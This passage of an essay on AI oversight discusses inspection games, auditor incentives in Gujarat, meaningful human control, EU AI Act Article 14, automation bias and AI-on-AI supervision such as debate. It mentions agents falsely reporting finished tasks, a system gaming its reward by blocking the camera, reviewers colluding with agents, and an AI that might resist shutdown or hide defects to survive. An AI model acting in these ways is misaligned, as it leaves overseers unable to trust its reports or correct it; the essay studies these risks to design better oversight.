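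The party under review may also respond to how often the reviewer checks. Suppose it gains 20 from a violation that gets through and loses 180 from one the reviewer catches. It is indifferent between violating and complying when the reviewer checks 10% of changes, because 0.9 × 20 = 0.1 × 180. The reviewer is indifferent between checking and not checking when 0.5% of changes contain violations. These two rates are the equilibrium, because at any other combination at least one party has a reason to change what it does.

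If the offender's penalty rises from 180 to 380, the reviewer needs to check only 5% of changes, but the rate of violations stays at 0.5% because it depends on the reviewer's costs. If instead the reviewer's loss doubles to 2,000, violations fall to 0.25%. In this model, punishing the offender more harshly only saves the overseer some work, while giving the overseer a larger stake reduces violations. This is a good argument for the view, but it applies less well to a coding agent whose mistakes don't depend on how often anyone checks.

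### What the overseer stands to lose by

A reviewer can have a stake in judging correctly or in the agent's success. In the first case, it gains by blocking unsound changes and approving sound ones, and loses by getting either wrong. In the second, it gains whenever the agent's work goes through. For example, a manager must sign off each release, and her bonus depends on releasing on time. She finds a violation that would cost her 1,000 if anyone traced it to her, which happens one time in ten, so her expected loss from approving is 100. Missing the deadline would cost her 300. She has plenty to lose, but she expects to lose more by blocking the change, so she approves it despite the violation she found.

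*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985 working paper; journal version 1986) treats this as a general problem of organisations. An owner employs a supervisor to watch a worker, and the worker and supervisor may form a coalition against the owner. According to Tirole, such coalitions can greatly reduce both the supervisor's effort and the information that reaches the owner. In a simplified version, suppose a bad report would cost the worker 300. The worker would pay the supervisor up to 300 to keep quiet, so the owner has to make an honest report worth at least 300 to the supervisor, on top of compensation for the work of checking.

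The supervisor can collude by keeping quiet about what it has found, or by accepting payment in advance not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to include payment in advance, and finds that the owner can ignore this kind of collusion if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost.

A coding agent has no money to bribe its reviewer, but a company can accidentally create the same common interest by training or selecting both models on how many tasks they complete together. The reviewer's reward then rises with each approval, even without a bribe. DeBardeleben's advice to give the components different objectives in effect guards against this.

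### Auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the kind of stake can matter. Since 1996, certain highly polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In principle the auditors had a good deal to lose. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, could strike off auditors for false reports, and let no firm audit the same plant for more than three years running. But few people checked the auditors' work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Taking the required measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, would have cost about 40,000, so presumably many auditors weren't taking them all.

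The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for two years at 233 of 473 plants, which they chose at random. They made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
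- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Among the plants that kept the old system, auditors reported that 7% exceeded the legal limit for suspended particles in the air, but repeat readings showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut such false readings by about 80%.

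The treated plants also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. This estimate is less secure than the one for false reports because it depends partly on several very high readings at plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons for thinking that the high readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

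Because all the treated plants received the whole package, the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues also argue that each part depends on the others. Without repeat readings, a plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor, and without random assignment, auditors could still win work by being known as lenient. They cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. They also compare the repeat readings to a contract that the economist David Rahman proposed, in which an employer randomly changes something to see whether the monitor reports it.

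Under the old system, auditors were unlikely to lose their licence for inaccurate reports, and they depended on the plant for next year's fee. The reform ended that dependence and gave them a credible stake in being right. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations where the new rules applied, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the result.

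### Could something else do the work of a stake?

People hold the manufacturer and the airline responsible for what an autopilot does, and the law could treat the payment company the same way. DeBardeleben accepts much of this, but points out that being able to sue afterwards doesn't explain what would have stopped the action. The company's liability has to lead it to set up permissions, reviews and records before the agent acts.

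Liability looks more useful under the inspection calculation than he suggests. If the company stands to lose 1,000 and a check costs it 5, it can configure the reviewer to check every change, whereas an employee with the same instructions might skip some. But the company may not bear the whole loss. If customers bear 900 of every 1,000, the company loses only 100, and its threshold for checking rises tenfold, from a 0.5% risk to 5%. It would then save money by skipping checks on changes between those thresholds, even though they ought to be checked. Liability also improves how often the reviewer checks more than how well, because frequency is easier to configure than care.

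Developers might try to give the AI system itself a stake, such as an interest in continuing to operate. DeBardeleben replies that most deployed systems have no lasting preferences about themselves, and that creating them would be risky. A system that wanted to survive might resist being shut down or hide its defects to keep its authority. A reviewer that expected the company to replace it for missing a fault would have reason to block anything doubtful and to hide from the auditor any fault it had already approved. Human employees do both, but an arrangement for controlling a powerful system shouldn't give that system a reason to evade control.

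The most serious objection is that a reviewer needs no deterrent if its training has made it diligent. The F-16's collision-avoidance system saves pilots although it has nothing to lose. Sterz and colleagues' condition of fitting intentions also seems to require only a reliable disposition to reduce risk. DeBardeleben answers that a system can learn objectives its developers didn't intend, and that this matters most when a rule competes with the task. That is true, but deterrence also fails, as it did for years in Gujarat. Whether training or deterrence fails more often in a particular job has to be measured and can't be inferred from accountability asymmetry.

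Training can also reproduce the problem of rare violations. Suppose developers penalise a reviewer by 5 for each careful check and by 1,000 for each violation it misses. The best policy is then to check only when the probability of a violation, p, is above 0.5%, as it was for the human reviewer, even though the deployed model has nothing to lose. The problem disappears if developers don't penalise checking. If they reward approvals, the reviewer resembles an auditor paid by the plant it audits. So a designer should ask which reports the training signal rewards, as Duflo and colleagues did for auditors' fees.

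A hierarchy of only AI systems could include random repeat checks, rewards for accuracy, and a rule that replaces reviewers that do badly. Replacement can improve a group of reviewers even if none of them cares about being replaced, because the worse ones leave. But the Gujarat experiment is mainly evidence that the same firms changed their behaviour when they expected someone to check, and it doesn't show that a model would do the same.

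### Coupling the payoffs

Instead of giving the overseer a separate stake, one could have the overseer and the overseen gain and lose together. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies an agent that chooses at each step whether to play (act on its own) or ask, while the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee. If the agent asks and the human oversees, the human can replace the proposed action or shut the system down. Otherwise, the action goes ahead.

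Their main theorem says that if the agent gains by playing where it would otherwise have asked, the human does not lose. It assumes that each party's value has two parts:

- agent's value = Φ(agent's policy, human's policy) + A(human's policy)
- human's value = Φ(agent's policy, human's policy) + B(agent's policy)

The agent's value and the human's value both include Φ. When the agent switches from asking to playing, A does not change, so any gain to the agent is a gain in Φ. The human's value changes by the same amount, plus any change in B. Overman and Bayati assume that B does not fall when the agent asks less, so the human gets no separate benefit from being asked. Under that assumption, a switch that benefits the agent also benefits the human.

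The theorem depends almost entirely on its assumptions. The simplest way to meet them is to give both parties the same reward, which subtracts a penalty for unsafe actions and small amounts for asking and overseeing. The two values are then equal, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the theorem becomes straightforward. They present the assumptions as specifications for a designer, not as facts about existing systems.

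In a grid world where the agent's usual route crossed lava, the two parties learned to avoid every violation while intervening on about 28% of steps. Overman and Bayati also trained two language models, one of them in the human's role, on office-style tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones. These results are some evidence that two AI systems can learn when oversight is worthwhile, at least when someone has already defined what counts as unsafe, but they are not evidence about how people would behave.

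At the payment company, a shared reward that left out duplicate refunds would give neither the agent nor the reviewer a reason to stop one. Separate stakes at least allow one party to object to what benefits the other. The overseer in this game also can't override an agent that chooses to play. Overman and Bayati deliberately exclude overrides to study why an agent might defer, but by Dennett's definition the human doesn't control an agent that declines to ask.

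They also work out what happens when the two rewards are only nearly the same. If each party's reward differs from the shared one by at most κ per step, a switch that benefits the agent can cost the human up to

4κ / (1 − γ),

where γ is the weight on a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. With γ at 0.99, the value used to train the agent in the grid world, and κ at 0.1, the cost of asking there, the limit is 40. The penalty for stepping into lava was 50. This is a worst case and typical losses may be far smaller, but a slight, lasting difference of interests is enough to weaken the guarantee considerably.

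### Outside evaluators and the Illinois audit law

AI companies are beginning to accept outside overseers. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator can see more than a visiting auditor, and sooner. But if the company chooses the evaluators, pays them and can remove them, they have a reason to keep it happy. Close contact may add to the problem, since Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who suggest that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial. The Gujarat results show, however, that better incentives can still change what auditors report. If an outside body selected and paid the evaluators, and only that body could withdraw them, they would lose most of their financial reason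 to be lenient. The arrangement would amount to control only if someone could also delay a release because of what the evaluators found.

Illinois went further in July 2026, when its governor signed a law making audits compulsory. From January 2028, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), a large developer of frontier AI (the most advanced models) must each year hire "a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with the law's rules on safety frameworks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the threshold at revenue above $500 million in the preceding year, and the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, the maximum first penalty is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

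The Illinois law has safeguards against auditors who are beholden to the companies they audit. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists expertise in frontier model safety and freedom from financial conflicts as requirements for auditors, and notes that a summary of the findings and a redacted report must be made public. Publication gives auditors some stake in being right, since readers can compare a favourable report with what happens later.

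But the developer retains the auditor, which ordinarily means choosing it, paying it and deciding whether to rehire it. Gujarat's old system had the same feature. An auditor that owns no shares in a developer can still want next year's contract, and may have few other developers to work for. Illinois could borrow from the experiment by having a state agency assign qualified auditors, pay them from a levy on developers, and send a second team to repeat a fifth of their tests without notice.

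## The view that a human must be in charge

An overseer with something to lose is usually a person, but many people who insist on a human overseer have other reasons. Much of the debate began with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Campaigners and governments have asked for "meaningful human control" over such weapons, and Just Security found three concerns behind the demand. The weapons could leave nobody accountable, let people off-load moral responsibility for killing, or get out of control on the battlefield. Only the last concern is about control in Dennett's sense, because a weapon that did exactly what its commander wanted could still raise the other two.

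The case for a human overseer of AI systems can rest on responsibility, on legitimacy, or on the claim that people and models make different mistakes.

### Why it might have to be a person

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave a well-known version of the responsibility argument in 2007. He imagined an autonomous weapon doing something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. Its programmers may have warned the army about its limits, its commander could not predict what it would choose, and punishing a machine makes little sense. Sparrow concluded that holding any of them responsible would be unfair, so using such weapons in war is wrong. The double refund raises the same problem on a small scale. The company's engineers didn't write the faulty code, and its managers didn't approve it. The reviewer did approve it, but can't answer to a customer who goes overdrawn when the company takes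 the extra money back.

This is an argument that good control needs a human, but it doesn't show that a human is necessary for control at all. A reviewer could block every faulty change without anyone being answerable for its work. A company could also name an answerable manager who had no means of stopping anything, and blaming her would be unfair for that reason. Fair responsibility therefore requires that some person has control, which is a reason to give people control but not evidence that machines can't have it.

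Legitimacy concerns who is entitled to decide. If people should govern what governs them, a customer denied a refund by a machine should be able to appeal to someone who can change the rule. This holds even if the machine applied the rule correctly, since reasonable people disagree about what refund policy is fair. The argument is stronger against a welfare office than against a shop, because a shop's customers can go elsewhere. It is also about whether control is good rather than whether it is effective, since a very effective overseer may have no right to its position. Legitimacy doesn't require a person to review every case. Few people object to traffic lights operating with nobody watching, because a public authority installed them and can remove them.

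The argument from difference is the only one of the three that could show that control itself needs a human. If people catch faults that models miss, oversight by models alone will let those faults through. But the argument must also show that nothing else catches them, and Auto GCAS saves pilots because it differs from both a pilot and a language model. The argument therefore depends on which mistakes people make and how working alongside a model affects their judgment.

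### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give an account of the human's role that a lot of later work builds on. They argue that a human's presence is not enough, because someone at the controls may have too little information, or too few options, to change what matters. They propose two conditions for control, drawn from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of free will, in which people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with agoraphobia who sees every reason to go out and help a stranger, but cannot leave the house, fails the first condition. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons very well but fails the second, because the reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous machine as part of the mechanism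 through which people act, and apply both conditions to the people and the machine together.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If either were different, the system would behave differently. One example of a failure is an image classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

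The payment reviewer could fail in the same way. Suppose it has learned to treat long rewrites of the refund code as risky and short ones as safe. It correctly blocks the double refund, but only because the agent rewrote two hundred lines. If the agent had introduced the same fault by changing one line, the reviewer would have approved it. The company wants the change blocked because customers should get what they are owed exactly once. The reviewer's verdict agrees with that reason here but doesn't track it. A reviewer that tracked the company's reasons would also respond when they changed. If the company decided to pay some customers twice to make up for an overcharge, that reviewer would let the change through.

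The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may justly blame them for its behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody meets this condition, because the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, and the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

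At the payment company, the supplier's engineers may know that the reviewer often misses faults in retry code, while the head of payments, who accepts that she must answer for wrong refunds, believes it catches them all. This can be fixed without changing the software if the supplier tells her and she understands the problem well enough to act on it, perhaps by adding a check at the point of payment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that people who will depend on a system should find out beforehand whether it will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers should make it possible for them to find out.

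Meeting both conditions does not guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack can meet them, and so could a payment company that instructed its agent to delay refunds and keep the interest. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven regard meaningful human control as necessary for a system to be good, but not sufficient. Other writers use the term more strictly. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, note that the term has no universally accepted definition, and would reserve the final decision in high-risk tasks for people, with AI only as a support.

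### Anticipatory oversight of agents

Agents take so many small actions that a person who approved each one would lose most of the benefit of having an agent. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, adapt the tracking condition to this problem. They imagine an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a good reason, such as a full diary. But over a week, the refusals fall mostly on students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The research leader would object to the pattern, but she couldn't have seen it in any single refusal.

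In their terms, the agent tracks her proximal reasons, which concern the action at hand, but not her distal reasons, such as her commitment to teaching. They want her to set out her distal reasons in a document they call a normative agenda before the agent starts. The agenda covers the agent's purpose, what it may and may not do, which values it should weigh when the rules don't cover a case, and when it must hand a decision back to a person. Afterwards she reviews what the agent has done and revises the agenda to add anything that was missing.

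The payment company might write in its agenda that the agent should make refunds quick and reliable, may not edit the list of approved requests, and should treat similar customers alike, and that a person must decide whenever a day's refunds rise by a quarter. An inspection might then show that a month of sensible changes to the retry code had slowed refunds for everyone with a foreign bank account. A reviewer that judged one change at a time could have approved them all without making a mistake by its own standard.

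The agent has to be able to follow such a document, and the person who inspects its records has to be able to read them. Baum and colleagues cite two reasons to doubt that agents meet these conditions. In a live test, Shapira and colleagues found eleven kinds of failure, including agents reporting that they had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. An inspector who read only the agents' reports would have missed these false claims. Kilov and colleagues found that language models do well on ethical puzzles that present only the relevant facts, but struggle to pick out the morally relevant features of a case from irrelevant detail, which makes up most of a month of refund logs. Baum and colleagues argue that if a high-risk agent needs anticipatory oversight and current technology can't support it, the deployment should wait.

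They also propose a form of responsibility called strict moral answerability. Whoever sets the agenda owes an explanation to the people harmed, whether or not she was at fault. She escapes blame if she can show that the agent did nothing wrong, or that the agenda had a gap she couldn't reasonably have noticed, but she still has to answer because she had the chance to take precautions. This is a good reply to Sparrow, since there is always someone who must answer for harms within her role. But it achieves this by weakening the link between answerability and control. The head of payments would be answerable even for a refund fault that nobody could have foreseen, so her answerability is no evidence that she had control over it. The account also covers a single person supervising agents, and Baum and colleagues say that it needs further work before it applies to institutions, so it doesn't yet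 cover the payment company.

### Tracking with nobody watching

A system could track people's reasons, at least for a time, with no human watching it. Engineers who study control look mainly at the causal link between a controller and a system, but *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* points out that tracking depends more on whether the system's behaviour varies with its controller's reasons. Auto GCAS tracks a pilot's reasons in this sense when it steers the aircraft away from a hillside while the pilot is unconscious.

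Some writers on autonomous weapons want a human operator to decide shortly before each attack. Roorda argues that no operator is needed at that stage if the commanders followed a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, when they chose to deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control can work at a distance, but doubt that commanders currently understand autonomous weapons well enough for the procedure to be enough. They also point out that people can make tracking easier by changing the surroundings. For example, a car that can't deal safely with cyclists may remain under meaningful human control on a road without cyclists.

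Still, tracking falls short of control because it doesn't provide a way to stop a system when the tracking fails. Suppose the payment reviewer tracks the company's reasons perfectly until a software update, and from then on approves everything. The company now needs a veto, a spending limit or an off switch, and the reviewer's earlier good behaviour supplies none of these. The company also needs a way to discover that the tracking has failed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do require a system's responsiveness to be demonstrable and verifiable, but a second program could carry out much of the verification. Their account requires a person because of the tracing condition and the stipulation that the reasons must be human ones. Both are part of their definition of meaningful human control, but that definition doesn't settle whether a system could be under control without humans.

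### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the part of the EU AI Act on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that "natural persons" can effectively oversee them while they are in use. In legal language, a natural person is a human being rather than a company, and on a plain reading the term also excludes a reviewer model. Such a model could be one of the safeguards, but people would still have to be able to oversee the system.

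The law requires that, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. The Article doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. Baum and colleagues argue that it allows people to set an agenda in advance, provided that the same people can also inspect and interrupt the agent.

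The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under European or national law, although a false match in these areas can do a great deal of harm.

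How much the second person adds depends on how independent the two are. If each would wrongly confirm 10 of every 100 false matches, and their errors are independent, about 1 in 100 gets past both. If the second person always follows the first, all 10 get through. The Act's explanatory recital, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. They may well be looking at the same two photographs and the same confidence score.

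None of this applies yet. According to EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the EU signed an amendment to the AI Act on 8 July 2026, and it is now in force. The National Law Review reports that the amendment postponed the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products already covered by their own safety legislation, such as medical devices, an online copy of *Article 14* gives the date as 2 August 2028. The payment company's refund code probably falls outside the high-risk categories.

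The postponement leaves time to decide what would count as compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a stop button exists and that someone has had training. In an experiment, testers could insert known faults into a day's work and count how many the overseer stops. The same overseer could easily pass one test and fail the other.

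### How people do in the role

Some of the early evidence on automation bias comes from flight simulator studies described in the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*. Professional pilots flew with an automated aid that sometimes missed a problem or gave a false prompt. When the aid failed and the pilots had the information in front of them to catch its mistake, they still erred about 55% of the time. The article gives no error rate for pilots without the aid, and some of them might have missed the same problems anyway. Still, the pilots did poorly in the situation where an overseer is supposed to be useful.

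Much of the work of overseeing AI agents is answering requests for permission. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review evidence that people who receive these requests repeatedly stop paying close attention to what they are approving. In one study they cite, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both habits save time and are usually harmless. The inspection calculation also predicts less checking when violations are rare, but here attention fades without anyone doing the calculation.

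Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, add that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its failures are difficult to notice. They did fieldwork with biologists and computer scientists who give coding agents ordinary laboratory tasks and then examine the outputs and logs. Some agents appeared to have finished a task, and only a closer look showed that they had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. The reviewers were specialists who had the time to look for such problems and whose job was to find them. Their cases show how a result can mislead a reviewer, but not how often that happens in ordinary work.

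People also lose skills they no longer use. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues report signs of the same decline in studies of sustained AI use, including weaker critical thinking and less ability to recognise abnormal cases. They describe some of this evidence as initial, such as a finding of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The problem may be worse for beginners. For example, a programmer who has reviewed refund code for two years but never written any may not recognise a bad retry.

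### Do people and models make the same mistakes?

The argument from difference depends on people being right where models are wrong. Even if they are, this may not help much once the model is much better than the person. According to the World Economic Forum's article, experts with a PhD score roughly 65% on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, and the leading model in 2026 scores roughly 94%, though the comparison is not perfectly clean. Even on the generous assumption that their mistakes are completely independent, an expert who overruled the model at every disagreement in 100 questions would correct about 4 of its 6 wrong answers and spoil about 33 of its right ones.

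The expert would be more useful if she could only ask for a second look. Her disagreement would then catch 4 of the 6 errors and cause about 33 unnecessary delays. Those delays could be justified for a release that might empty a bank account, but not for a change to the colour of a button. Independent errors make an overseer useful only if her doubts lead to a sensible next step.

Human and model errors are unlikely to be completely independent. Language models learn from what people write, so they probably pick up some common human misunderstandings, and a subtle timing fault is hard for anyone to see. Other model errors are very unlike human ones, such as identifying a wolf by the snow around it, but that difference doesn't necessarily help a human overseer. According to Mitchell and colleagues, AI systems err in patterns that people can't reliably detect by reviewing outputs. The wolf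 classifier's labels, for example, were correct until it was shown a husky in snow.

Seeing the model's answer first makes the overlap worse. Research that Mitchell and colleagues cite supports Sterz and colleagues' warning about anchoring. Suppose the payment reviewer has approved 100 faulty changes, and an engineer who read them without seeing the approvals would catch 60. If she sees the approvals first and drops half of her objections as a result, she catches 30, though she knows just as much about refunds. The number of faults that both she and the model miss rises from 40 to 70.

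A person can also adopt a model's mistake by relying on evidence the model produced. Suppose the coding agent treats a retry as successful once the bank accepts it. It writes the faulty refund code and a test that checks only whether the bank accepted the payment. The test passes, and an engineer who trusts passing tests approves the change. She didn't make the agent's error herself, but her decision depends on it. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a longer loop, since developers commonly train models on human feedback. If people approve things carelessly and a company trains its next reviewer model on their approvals, that model will learn to approve the same kinds of mistakes.

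### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails. Like the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the people inside, this person shields the technology and the company behind it from much of the damage. Passi and Singh apply the idea to users of AI agents. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users that they were "always in control" because the agent asked permission for consequential actions and they could interrupt it at any time. Passi and Singh reply that a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to pause it.

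Suppose the payment company puts an engineer on the night shift to confirm the reviewer's approvals, two hundred a night. When the double refund goes out, she will be on record as having approved it. The company can now name a responsible person, as the responsibility argument seemed to require, but it has only moved the unfairness that troubled Sparrow onto somebody junior. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warned that holding people responsible when they lack the relevant control is unfair and difficult to enforce in court. Customers may be worse off too. Baum and colleagues cite research by Faas and colleagues on how a human in the loop can make decisions look legitimate when the human did not really control them.

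### Giving people a better job

Defenders of human oversight reply that these failures come from badly designed jobs. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses where judgment matters, and employers to rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and preserve their skills. Passi and Singh would assign oversight only to people with the time, training and authority to intervene. The World Economic Forum's article recommends regular practice without the AI system, as pilots practise flying by hand, and rules requiring overseers to show they can override it.

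The reply is partly fair. The 737 MAX case doesn't show that automatic protection never works, and the night engineer is no better a test of what people can do. The audit reform in Gujarat is good evidence that redesigning a human overseer's job can greatly improve the results. But the auditors had failed largely because of their incentives, and better pay wouldn't necessarily help someone whose attention has faded or who has forgotten how refunds work. Much of what Mitchell and colleagues recommend is also based on research into other kinds of automation and still needs testing with AI agents.

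Good jobs for overseers are also expensive. If a careful reading takes fifteen minutes, two hundred changes take fifty hours, which is more than eight people can do in a day if each reads attentively for six hours. With that many reviewers, the company might as well write the code itself. It could afford to have one engineer read twenty changes a day, some chosen at random and others because they involve money. She would form her own view of each change before seeing the reviewer's. She could spend the rest of her time setting limits, writing some refund code to keep in practice, and looking for patterns across the month.

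That is a sensible job, and close to what Baum and colleagues describe, but it means that a person no longer checks each action before it takes effect. For nine changes in ten, if anything stops the double refund, it will be a machine. The engineer decides what the machines should prevent, checks whether they are preventing it, and can change or remove them if they aren't. Responsibility and legitimacy arguably require nothing more of her. Whether the company also needs her to catch faults depends on how well the machines could check one another without her.

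## The view that AI systems can supervise one another

The payment company's engineer reads twenty changes a day and leaves the rest to machines. In *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, Tallinn and Ngo expect people to fall further behind in both the quantity and quality of their supervision. Training an AI system with rewards can take billions of steps, far more than people could grade. As a system improves, people also find it harder to tell whether it is doing what they intended. Chess and Go experts already struggle to tell a program's blunders from its brilliant moves. In one experiment, a person rewarded a system for grasping a ball with a robotic claw, and the system learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping. A second person watching the same camera would probably have rewarded it too.

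According to Tallinn and Ngo, the main proposals for better supervision use AI systems to help supervise other AI systems. Some give a person better tools. A reward model, for example, learns to imitate a person's grades, so a limited number of grades can guide a very long training run. Others delegate the supervision itself to an AI system, which might have its own AI supervisor. Tallinn and Ngo call this recursive supervision. The payment reviewer is a delegate because the changes it approves go live. It would be a tool if it only marked suspicious lines for the engineer to read.

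Software companies already offer both. GitHub, where many programmers keep their code, introduced its Copilot reviewer to comment on proposed changes without approving or blocking them, so a person decides. The Claude Code mode that henryaj uses is closer to delegation. According to Anthropic's documentation, its classifier receives the user's requests and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations. If the classifier blocks the agent repeatedly, the decision goes back to the user. In Baum and Laux's terms, hiding the explanations helps the classifier judge independently of the agent instead of through it.

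A tool can turn into a delegate if people stop paying attention to it. Tallinn and Ngo describe experiments in which people stopped supplying new grades while the system kept training. It eventually learned behaviour that the reward model scored highly but people didn't want. The payment company would run the same risk if it kept training its agent on the approvals of a reviewer that nobody corrected.

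### Which of the two should be more capable?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that the capability gap should favour the overseer. In his writing on informed oversight, he argues that an overseer can reward a system reliably only if it knows what the system knows. Suppose the coding agent has worked out that its new code pays some customers twice, and the reviewer hasn't. The reviewer will approve the change, and if the company trains the agent on these approvals, the agent will learn to write more code like it. Christiano's training method, iterated amplification, gives the overseer an advantage by having a person work with several copies of the current model to supervise the training of the next one.

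The payment company could similarly give the reviewer more time, more tests and more of the company's records than the agent has. Using a more capable model as the reviewer is less practical, since the company would presumably want its best model to write the code. It is impossible if the agent already uses the most capable model in existence.

Others hope that a weaker overseer will be enough, because checking work is often easier than doing it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a simulated robot doing a backflip. Someone who couldn't work out how to move its joints can still see whether it landed on its feet. But the paper also gives an example where checking is no easier. If AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, shows its next move, only a player of roughly the same strength can tell whether the move is good.

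If a model claims that a particular input makes refund code pay twice, anyone can check by running the code on that input. But if it claims that no input does, one successful run proves very little, because every other input remains untested. A reviewer that objects is usually claiming that a particular fault exists, while one that approves is usually claiming that there are none. So a weak overseer can confirm a strong model's report of a fault much more easily than its assurance that there are no faults, and the company needs that assurance before it releases anything.

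Experiments suggest that the size of the capability gap between overseer and overseen matters. Overman and Bayati summarise 2024 work by Kenton and colleagues, who had weak language models judge strong ones. The weak judges succeeded in some settings but failed when the gap became too large.

### Debate

Irving and colleagues propose handling claims that are hard to check by rewarding a second model for finding flaws in them. In their zero-sum debate game, two models answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things.

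Suppose the coding agent says the new refund code is safe to release, and a critic says it isn't. The critic claims the code will pay a customer twice if the bank is slow to confirm the first payment. The agent replies that the bank refuses a second payment with the same reference number. The critic answers that the code gives each retry a new reference number, and points to the line that does so. The judge reads that line, sees that the critic is right, and awards it the debate. The judge didn't have to find the fault or understand the rest of the code.

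If the line had reused the old reference, the agent would have won, so the critic gains nothing by inventing faults. The agent also can't avoid losing by offering a different repair halfway through, because a debater that switches arguments loses. These rules keep a debate short. One debate follows a single path through the huge number of possible arguments about the refund code, just as one game of Go follows a single path through all possible games. A novice who couldn't assess the moves can still count the score at the end of the game.

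Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. In their first, very simple test, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few of its pixels, and two debaters competed to convince it by revealing pixels. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, and with four, from 48.2% to 85.2%. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but couldn't fake them. At the payment company, the judge would likewise have to read the disputed line in the real code, not in a debater's quotation of it.

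Later experiments with language gave mixed results. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a 2022 experiment in which debate didn't make judges more accurate, and a 2024 experiment in which both human and model judges became more accurate as the debaters got stronger. Its own experiment found that training models to debate improved judge accuracy.

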